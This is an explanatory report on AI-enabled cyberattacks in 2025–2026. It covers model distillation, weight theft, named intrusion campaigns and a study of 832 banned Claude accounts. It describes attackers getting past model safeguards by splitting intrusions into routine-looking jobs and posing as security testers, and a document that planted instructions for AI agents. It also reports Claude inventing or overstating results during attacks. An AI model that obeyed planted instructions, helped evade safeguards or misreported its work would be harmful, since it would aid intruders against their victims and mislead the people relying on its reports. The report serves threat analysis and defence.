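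The gap is estimated from tests, which may not measure every ability a real intrusion requires. The delay before a new open model causes harm could be longer than the gap because attackers need time to adopt the model and build scaffolding for it, or shorter if they can steal access to the closed model first. The best closed models also keep improving, so their safeguards still matter after an open model matches an earlier version. GTG-50020 probably would not have spent so much effort on an unreleased model if open models had served its purpose equally well.

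### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" AI model, records the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate them. Companies do this legitimately with their own models. It becomes a security problem when a rival secretly does it to a commercial model, because the student may gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

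Most of the known offenders are AI companies rather than hackers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate millions of exchanges with Claude. By September, it had blamed seven Chinese laboratories for further campaigns. The largest, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Much of the effort went into extracting Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models.

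In one campaign aimed at hacking, researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu used public records of software flaws to write practice hacking challenges before the company released its GLM 5.3 model. They first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up when its protections against hacking requests spoiled the results. They then had another American company's best model solve the challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6, an older and less capable Anthropic model with weaker protections than Fable, mainly to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

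Hackers benefit indirectly if the copied abilities end up in a model that anyone can download. These abilities may extend beyond the subjects the copier asked about. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model could gain dangerous hacking abilities even when the recorded exchanges contained little about hacking.

A developer can detect some distillation because it requires so many requests. Anthropic looks for these high volumes, blocks suspicious requests and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reports that Google blocked more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model. Restricting access also seems to help. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which the public cannot use.

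The accusations come from a company that competes with the laboratories it accuses, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the student model improved. Chinese developers also do their own research, so it is hard to say how much wider the gap between open and closed models would be without distillation.

In two of the copying campaigns, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. This unexpectedly let Anthropic see those requests. One came from a person who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. He submitted camera footage to track an individual, believing he was using Moonshot's Kimi. Even if someone deliberately chooses a Chinese model, an American company may therefore end up with a record of their requests.

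### Theft of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as very large files. A thief who copied them would have the newest model without the four-month wait and could remove its safeguards. The developer could not disable the copy and might not know it existed. Running it would still take powerful computers, which a state could provide more easily than a small criminal group.

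In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND defines five security levels (SLs), one for each of its five levels of attack. A company reaches a security level when it can probably stop attacks at the matching level.

| Level | Attackers that the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Individual professionals making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at random |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
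| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states |

To reach higher security levels, RAND recommends that companies keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access to the weights, plan for dishonest employees, and protect the weights even while the model is running. RAND expected the top level to take years of further investment.

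Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which took effect in May 2025, was meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack widely without singling out the company. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target Anthropic. This scope places the standard roughly at SL3. One measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are such large files, this gives staff more time to notice a theft.

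OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for model weights in August 2026, after concluding that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which class of attacker these measures should stop, so they cannot be placed on RAND's scale. Neither company promised in its statement that it could withstand a leading state's highest-priority operation.

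Public evidence of states trying to steal AI models is limited. In February 2026, Google (2026) said it had not observed state-backed or similarly persistent groups directly attacking leading AI models, though private companies frequently tried to copy models through their answers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by September Google had seen Chinese hackers target proprietary AI research and models, both at AI companies and at organisations that use AI in government, the military, healthcare and the media. Another Chinese-aligned group has been trying since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists in the United States. Interest in AI secrets is therefore well documented, but a competent spy service would try to hide a successful theft of weights.

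## Documented attacks that used AI

In the best-documented attacks, the hackers used commercial accounts or open-weight models and did not need to steal a model's weights. How much outsiders know about an attack depends on who found it. An AI developer can read what the hackers asked its model to do but may not see what happened inside the victim's network. A security firm investigating a break-in sees the damage but often cannot tell which model the hackers used. Some of the fullest records come from hackers who carelessly left their servers open to the internet.

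### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main source on GTG-1002, a campaign the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins.

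The attackers built software around the coding agent Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each job looked like routine security work. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Most of their hacking tools were free programs made for professional security testers. The code they wrote themselves mainly connected these tools to Claude and kept track of each break-in over several days.

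A person entered a target, and Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a weakness, wrote an exploit and tested it. Claude needed a person's approval before using the exploit to break in. Once inside, it collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened and moved between machines, while a person authorised access to especially sensitive systems. Claude also searched stolen databases and sorted the contents by their intelligence value, but a person made the final decision on what to take. Claude kept notes throughout that would let another operator continue the work. Anthropic thinks the group later handed its access to other teams.

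Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, the hands-on steps of the intrusions. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. In both examples, the person's share of the combined time was between about 1% and 14%, not counting the time spent building the software.

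Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The critics' objections

When Anthropic published its account, critics objected that the evidence was thin, that the company was reporting on its own product, and that it had released no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Other organisations can search their own records for these indicators to protect themselves and to check the account.

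The complaint about evidence is fair. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, named no victims and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. The attackers relied on common tools, so they may have left few distinctive files for Anthropic to publish, but they must still have connected from IP addresses, which are also indicators.

The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to check. Anthropic based it on the pace, number and pattern of the attackers' requests, which peaked at several per second. Nobody can type that fast, so software must have been sending them. But Anthropic did not define a unit of tactical work, and a simple count of requests would give a failed login the same weight as the discovery of a flaw.

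The influence of Anthropic's commercial interest is harder to judge. Describing Claude as doing the work of a hacking team advertises its abilities, and Anthropic ended its account by recommending AI for defence. But the company also admitted that attackers had fooled Claude and that Claude had invented results, which an advertisement would be unlikely to include.

Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism. Its September 2026 report names malware and gives technical indicators for several newer cases, but adds no indicators for GTG-1002. It also notes that one of the newer cases matches a campaign that Microsoft described independently in July. Security companies have found other attackers using Claude Code in a similar way, so there is now little reason to doubt that the method works. Those cases cannot confirm how many organisations GTG-1002 attacked, how much of the work Claude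 did or who was behind it. The Russian security firm F6 gave the same figures for GTG-1002 in CNews, but offered no new evidence for them.

### Three campaigns from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a spying campaign, a series of extortion attacks and a search for new software flaws. Hackers had Claude do much of the work in all three, but they supervised it differently in each.

GTG-20006, a Russian-linked espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations. Its main victims were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, along with companies involved in military drones. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what the company planned to release next.

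The attackers broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected guests' connections to their own servers and tried to install malware on the guests' devices. They then searched stolen hotel records for people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft also described this method, under the name CaptiveCrunch. The attackers also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology agency.

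Claude helped at every stage of GTG-20006. Agents prepared the phishing websites, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Claude also ran commands inside victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person chose each target and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several hackers it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters. They steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victim pays. One French-speaking hacker ran software that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. These, along with stolen credentials from programmers' accounts, gave the hacker access to most of the victims that Anthropic could confirm.

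The affiliates often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave Claude a general goal, such as finding customer data, and Claude examined the network, wrote and ran programs, and kept trying until it finished. After breaching one software provider, an affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's business customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work.

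The hackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They said that they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, and that two of their extortion victims had paid them rewards for reporting security flaws, but Anthropic presents both statements only as claims.

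GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, including the undergraduates mentioned earlier, that targeted about 50 organisations. Its members took student data from an education company, entered a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. One of the undergraduates had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not identify a government agency that directed it.

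The group's most unusual work was its search for zero-days. Claude reverse-engineered security products, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products in the group's own laboratory. When an exploit failed, Claude revised it and tried again, even while the operators were away. It found several previously unknown flaws in a major product that companies use to detect intruders, and produced working exploits for several families of network equipment. Separately, 13 agents collected public military and government material on a schedule. People designed these systems, read their output and took a more direct part in some of the break-ins.

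Of the three, GTG-10007 may matter most in the long run, because a working exploit can be sold or reused against many victims. But most of the direct harm from its work has yet to happen, while the ShinyHunters affiliates had already taken millions of people's data. GTG-20006 falls between them because it stole less than the affiliates took from some of their victims, but a government at war can do more with the design of a drone's vision system than with a list of airline passengers.

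### How the 2025 extortion case differed

In August 2025, a few months before it disclosed GTG-1002, Anthropic reported on an extortionist it called GTG-2002. The attacker entered victims' internal networks through compromised VPNs. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which programmers let AI write their code, and stressed that people were still directing the operation.

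The ShinyHunters affiliates committed a similar crime a year later, but left more of it to Claude, giving it goals instead of steps and attacking several victims at the same time. Anthropic also calls their work "vibe hacking", so the two cases differ in degree. The attackers still usually got in through stolen passwords, unpatched systems and phishing rather than a new kind of attack, but one person needed less labour to exploit them.

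All of Anthropic's September cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, the company found no misuse of its more capable Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to help with harmful hacking, which may explain much of the result. But the public cannot use the Mythos models, so hackers had fewer chances to misuse them, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. The hackers in these cases did their damage without Anthropic's most capable models, so the cases are a poor guide to what they could do with unrestricted access to one.

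### Google's cases

Google develops the Gemini models and also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, so it can study attacks that used its rivals' models.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular program for managing computers over the web. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

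Google inferred that the criminals had used AI by examining the exploit, which contained tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score. It did not have their conversations with a model. Google had "high confidence" that they had used AI, though it did not think they had used Gemini. The type of flaw also provides some support, because the targeted software contained an exception that contradicted its login rule. Ordinary scanning software tends to miss this kind of mistake, but a language model may notice it by reading the code. This evidence does not show how much of the work the model did.

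The same report describes state-linked groups using AI at earlier stages of an attack. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to search for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents recorded what they learned and used those records to choose their next tool. Google described this as automated reconnaissance and testing, and did not report a theft.

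Google also examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses a Gemini model while it runs. The malware sends the model a description of what is on the phone's screen, and the model returns where to tap, so the malware can operate the phone without a person watching. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store, and it disabled the attacker's accounts and other resources.

By September, Google had investigated an attack in which AI ran much of the operation. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes the investigation, in which Google's Mandiant found that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. AI agents looked for weaknesses, fixed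 problems as they arose and changed internet addresses without human help. Because the attack came from the first victim's computers, its traffic looked more legitimate.

Google said in that report that it had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. In one espionage case it described, Chinese hackers had only tried to build such a system with Gemini before Google shut down their accounts and other resources.

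Two months later, Google reported the first attack system it had seen that could find and exploit flaws without human involvement. Researchers discovered the system, exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left open. The system compared versions of popular web programs from before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it. According to Help Net Security, the server also held data stolen from victims, and a note described one set of AI keys as being for a "pilot". The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

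The flaws exploit_agent used were N-days, but victims may have had little time to install the updates. In another case from Google's November report, someone began attacking hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, four days after the flaws became public. IT-Administrator reports that the attacker probably used a language model. The speed of the attack doesn't prove this, because skilled hackers were exploiting new flaws within days before they had AI.

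Some attackers exploit the AI tools that victims already have. Google suspects a North Korean group of changing Claude Code settings at cryptocurrency companies so that starting the program also downloaded malware, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. In October, F6 found a malicious document containing instructions for AI agents to collect files from the victim's computer. A developer that only looked for hackers among its own customers would miss both attacks, because the person using the AI is the victim.

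### CrowdStrike's cases

In October 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike described four previously unreported groups that had used AI agents in attacks between May and August. Like the operator of exploit_agent, they had left their AI systems exposed on the internet, so researchers could read the instructions and see which models the groups had used, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. The models included several versions of Claude and DeepSeek's open-weight models.

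The table combines details from Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026) and a Russian-language summary of CrowdStrike's findings.

| Group | Targets and outcome | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish- and English-speaking | Attacked at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina; stole passwords, and patient records from at least one | One agent chose the next step from a prepared plan and a second carried it out | Wrote the plan and set up the agents |
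| Probably Chinese-speaking | Chose more than 20 targets; broke into government bodies in two countries | Worked almost alone in one system, and divided the work among specialised agents in another | Built both systems and reached Claude through a Chinese proxy service |
| Low-skilled Indonesian hacker | Broke into several Indonesian government sites and some private companies | Carried out break-ins using 819 sets of ready-made instructions | Collected the instructions, mostly from public sources, and sometimes pushed the model to keep trying |
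| Russian-speaking | Stole data on the business customers of an American software company; broke into a government site | Ran a seven-stage attack from one command and chose its own methods | Designed the stages and started the attack |

The Indonesian case is the clearest evidence here that AI can enable a beginner to carry out an intrusion. The attacker knew little about security and still got into government systems, though his targets may have been easy. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said none of the four groups depended on new techniques or unknown flaws. They used AI to find common security problems quickly and in large numbers.

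The groups also mostly used older models, probably to save money, so the attacks, like Anthropic's cases, reveal little about the most capable models. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that agents may be turning basic intrusions into something anyone can buy or download. But CrowdStrike was almost certain that intrusions using agents would become more common and sophisticated.

CrowdStrike's findings are evidence that Anthropic is not the only company seeing this kind of misuse. CrowdStrike does not develop Claude, and it had the attackers' own files. But it sells protection against hackers, so it also gains from public concern. A bigger problem is that investigators find this evidence through the attackers' mistakes. In a separate case, Unit 42 studied an attack agent running mainly on DeepSeek after the agent accidentally exposed its own files. A competent spy service is less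 likely to make such mistakes, so public cases probably overrepresent careless hackers.

CrowdStrike's largest case involved VAPOR PANDA, a group that it links to China. From 17 October, the group used an attack program called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX is scaffolding that supplies a separate model with hacking tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides the work among agents. VAPOR PANDA ran it mainly on DeepSeek, so an American developer could not have stopped the campaign by closing an account.

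CrowdStrike said the attackers had compromised about 140 organisations, but this figure seems to include intrusions in which it had only moderate confidence. It confirmed that the attackers went further in nine of these, for example by installing malware and trying stolen passwords on other machines. These figures come from The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which also reports that a human operator typed instructions to the agents in Chinese, including one to look for computers without CrowdStrike's security software.

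ARTEX sometimes ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with the usual maximum of about 40 for a person. A faster attacker can try more routes and more victims before anyone responds, though many of those commands may achieve nothing. Google says programs like ARTEX also leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike published technical indicators for this campaign that other organisations can use to look for the same intruders.

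Other hackers were using ARTEX at about the same time. Microsoft linked it to Storm-0940, another China-aligned group, which in several cases gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* records a further campaign that stole data from South Korean financial organisations, which CrowdStrike thought was probably the work of one person in China. In November, according to ETV Bharat, the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once. The program's developer had withdrawn it in October because of the misuse, but copies were still circulating.

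### What people still decide

The AI's autonomy in Anthropic's cases ranged from hackers talking to Claude as they might to an engineer helping them write malware, to agents attacking several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. Autonomy could also vary within a single campaign. In GTG-20006, a person made each targeting decision, but scheduled programs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with nobody involved. One percentage for a whole campaign, like the 80 to 90% for GTG-1002, doesn't show these differences.

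People still make most of the decisions about which victims to attack, which results to trust and what to do with stolen data. They tend to give agents jobs whose results software can check. GTG-20006's agents could keep changing malware until security products no longer detected it, and GTG-10007's agents could run an exploit in a laboratory to see whether it worked. There is no such test for whether a stolen document will interest a ministry or how much a company will pay to keep its data private.

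People still need to check what AI models produce, because some results look right but are wrong. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online, and defenders had to test each one. An attacker who cannot tell whether a result is real may waste days on it or alert the victim. If the attacker's agent can run its own tests, these failures waste only some time and money.

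Anthropic says a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. In its view, autonomy mainly reduces the labour and skill that each attack requires, which makes it worthwhile to attack victims that hackers would once have ignored. Small organisations that relied on being unimportant therefore have more reason to worry than one would infer from the autonomy figures alone.

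F6 told CNews that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks in real conditions because they take a lot of resources and are difficult to carry out. It said people combine models instead. In an example it gave from Mexico, one group used an OpenAI model to analyse a victim's servers, then passed the results to Claude, which helped the group exploit flaws.

This is consistent with Google's account of exploit_agent because the two companies were describing different things. F6 meant an attack with no human direction at all, and none of the cases above clearly meets that standard. Exploit_agent worked without a person from the software update to the attack. That is an important part of an intrusion, and Google was right to treat it as new. But someone still had to set the system up, and the concentration on French websites suggests that a person chose where to aim it.

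F6's point about resources is true for some attackers. ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input during a single intrusion. Google found stolen access selling for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, so that input would cost from $140 to $35,000. A gang could easily pay the lower price, and a hacker who had stolen the access himself would pay nothing, so cost is unlikely to hold back determined attackers for long.

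The difficulty of running such an attack is probably a more lasting obstacle. An agent working in an unfamiliar network has to recover from its own errors, detect false results and stop at the right point. Attackers have made progress by writing detailed plans and having some agents direct others. But VAPOR PANDA kept an operator in charge of its agents, and the Indonesian hacker with 819 sets of instructions still had to tell his model to keep going.

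## What large samples of banned accounts show

Most of the cases above became public because they were unusual or the attackers were careless, so they are weak evidence about ordinary misuse. The best evidence comes from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They examined which parts of an attack people used Claude for and which users posed the most risk.

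### How the researchers built the sample

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The sample excludes other accounts it banned that year that lacked enough detail to analyse. For each account, the researchers summarised what the user had done, identified the attack techniques in the summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics that MITRE then listed.

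Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the American telecommunications company's annual study of break-ins, includes an earlier version of the data, covering 793 attackers. According to Verizon, the observations include both users who had Claude write code for a technique and users who had it carry the technique out. Someone who asked for a password-stealing program therefore counts the same as someone whose agent stole passwords.

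The study also treats each account as one attacker. But some attackers rotate through several accounts, and many use more than one company's models, so a single account may show only part of an attack.

### What people used Claude for

Users mostly wanted help with preparing an attack or hiding it.

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
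| Developing capabilities, mainly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Gaining higher permissions, or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

In the hospital attack described earlier, the typical user in this sample would have asked Claude to write the malware and hide it from the hospital's security software. Only 54 of the 832 users asked Claude for help with the kind of step that takes an attacker from the receptionist's computer to the patient records. The late stages of an attack (gaining higher permissions, moving through the network, removing data and causing damage) together made up only 8.7% of all observations.

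Few accounts used Claude for the later stages of an attack, although about 80% used Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them. Some users may have preferred to do the later work themselves or with ordinary hacking software. Others may never have reached those stages because Anthropic banned them while they were still preparing. A developer that bans attackers early will see few late-stage attacks, even if many were planned.

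The sample also contains relatively little tampering with cloud systems, which occurred in several of the 2026 cases above. Many of those attacks happened after the sample ended in March, so the study may already be out of date on this point.

### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

The researchers gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. It is the sum of three parts:

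- **Threat**, up to 35 points: how clearly the user intended harm, how skilled they seemed, how they tried to avoid detection, and any intelligence linking them to known attackers.
- **Vulnerability**, up to 35 points: how much the model could help with the harm requested, and how easily the user could automate the work. Claude Code and the API score highest on the latter.
- **Impact**, up to 30 points: the actual or possible consequences, as judged by Anthropic's automated classifiers and its investigators.

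A traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact. "Vulnerability" normally means a weakness in the victim's defences, whereas in ARiES it means the model's capacity to help. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. But it also makes the whole score zero if any factor is zero.

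Suppose one user with clear criminal intent gets Claude to write working ransomware, but investigators have found no victim. A second user clumsily attempts fraud and causes minor losses. The table gives invented scores for both. The multiplied score is the product of the three parts, each expressed as a fraction of its maximum, scaled to 100.

| User | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
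|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware writer | 28 of 35 | 28 of 35 | 0 of 30 | 56 | 0 |
| Clumsy fraudster | 14 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 12 of 30 | 40 | 6.4 |

Addition ranks the ransomware writer first, while multiplication ranks the fraudster first. Multiplication gives the ransomware writer a score of 0, so a developer using it would ignore the account until someone was hurt. If investigators later found that the ransomware had hit a hospital and raised its impact to 15, the multiplied score would rise from 0 to 32 and the added score from 56 to 71.

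Guru and colleagues chose addition for this reason. They also wanted to catch the opposite case, in which an inexperienced user with no bad intent accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplying would score that case as no risk, even though the developer has good reason to find out how it happened.

The disadvantage is that very different accounts can get the same total. An account with the maximum for threat and vulnerability scores 70 even if it has affected no one, and another could reach 70 by doing moderate harm to many victims. The researchers say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't estimate losses. They sometimes describe high scorers as getting the most uplift, but measuring uplift would require knowing what the same people could have done without Claude.

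### Why skill and technique counts are poor guides

In this sample, neither an attacker's technical skill nor the number of techniques they used was closely related to risk, though security teams have often judged attackers by both. The correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28 for skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques, so each accounts for only about 7 or 8% of the variation in risk.

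The researchers removed skill from the score before calculating the first correlation, because otherwise they would partly have been comparing skill with itself. Removing it changed the ranking of accounts only slightly, and the top six stayed in the same order.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The median for the whole sample was also 16. The researchers think that five years ago this range might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation. One explanation for the small difference between skill levels is that Claude now supplies much of the variety that used to require experience.

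The true correlation between skill and risk may be stronger than the measured 0.28. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tool use, but an expert who hands everything to an agent may write much the same prompts as a beginner. Errors in the grades would weaken the measured correlation. The most skilled hackers are probably also the best at avoiding bans, so the sample is probably missing some accounts that combined high skill with high risk.

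The researchers' main example is the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which scored the maximum of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The researchers plausibly attribute the campaign's score to the attackers' scaffolding, but the score may also reflect how closely Anthropic investigated it. Anthropic confirmed real break-ins in this case, whereas investigators know much less about the consequences of a typical account's activity, which could keep that account's impact score down.

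Moving through a victim's network was the best single marker of risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that gap may arise because this activity has one of the highest weights in the score. Anthropic expects the marker to become less useful as more attackers use AI inside networks.

### Whether misuse is getting worse

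In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The kind of help people wanted also changed. Listing the valid accounts inside a network, which usually follows a break-in, became 8.9% more common, and automated removal of data rose by 6.2%. Developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

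Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activity carries more risk. The rise in the share of riskier accounts does not show that there are more attackers, because a share can grow while the total shrinks. The main problem with the claim about risk is that the sample contains only people Anthropic caught.

Suppose 1,200 people misuse Claude in each half-year: 400 are medium risk or higher, and 800 are low risk. In the first half, Anthropic catches a quarter of each group (100 higher-risk and 200 low-risk users), so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, it again catches 200 low-risk users, but better detection finds 250 higher-risk users. The higher-risk share of banned accounts is now 56%, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

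The researchers accept that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. It could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier users relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in a year, but it is possible, particularly if the company concentrated on activity inside victims' networks. That focus would also explain some of the shift in techniques.

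The change may have been smaller than the labels suggest. Fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers in Verizon's version of the data were rated high or critical, so if the categories were the same in both analyses, nearly all of the movement was from low to medium. The line between those two categories must also have been near the middle of the scores, where a small general rise pushes many accounts across. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would produce the whole change.

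Anthropic also scored its own users with its own classifiers and model, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercise without the private records. It is hard to say which way any bias would run, because a high result would make the company's monitoring look necessary and a low one would make its product look safe. Part of the score also depends on how much the model can help, so a more capable Claude could raise the scores of people who were asking for the same things as before. The danger would then have increased because of the model, not because the attackers had become more ambitious.

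The direction of the trend is probably right. Later in 2026, CrowdStrike and Google found agents working inside victims' networks. Some of their evidence came from servers the attackers had left exposed, so it did not depend on Anthropic's ability to detect misuse. But the rise from 33% to 56% does not reliably measure how much more dangerous attackers became.

### What breach records add

Records of break-ins avoid some of these problems because they begin with the victims. Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, with information from nearly 100 contributors. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common way in. The share that began with stolen passwords fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon had begun counting some deception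 separately.

These figures do not measure how many attackers used AI. A victim can often tell that someone exploited a flaw in its website, but not whether a model wrote the exploit. Verizon asked whether AI use would be visible to the organisation under attack, and therefore relied on Anthropic's data for its section on AI. The two reports describe largely the same accounts, so their agreement about how people misuse Claude is not independent confirmation.

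Verizon could, however, compare what Claude's users attempted with what happened to victims. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet its share of breaches stayed at 16%. AI may have produced more or better-written phishing emails without making them more successful against organisations. It could still have helped criminals defraud individuals, whom the report does not cover. Exploiting software flaws made up another 32% of the AI-assisted techniques, and the breach figures for this method rose. AI might have contributed, but the median organisation also had 16 flaws to fix from the US government's list of those known to be under attack, up from 11 the year before.

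Verizon also tested whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with no more than one known example. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

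That is good evidence that most users wanted help with ordinary techniques, but weaker evidence that AI had produced nothing new, because Verizon could count only observations that matched an existing catalogue entry. An agent that ran a whole intrusion by itself would appear in the data as a series of familiar steps. Verizon warned that its assessment might be obsolete by the time it was published in May 2026, and the breaches it studied all happened before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002.

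In its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon says attackers are using AI to cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. This may be true of some attacks, but the breach figures above cannot show that AI was the cause. CrowdStrike said that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025, according to News Times' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026). That figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, not attacks caused by AI, so it could rise because the groups became busier or because CrowdStrike added more groups to the category.

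### Known flaws, exploited faster

OpenAI's threat reports are collections of cases, so they give no rates to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, found that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in their work, which helps explain why one company's records are incomplete. The cases in the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are mostly scams and covert influence operations, so they are more informative about deception than about breaking into networks.

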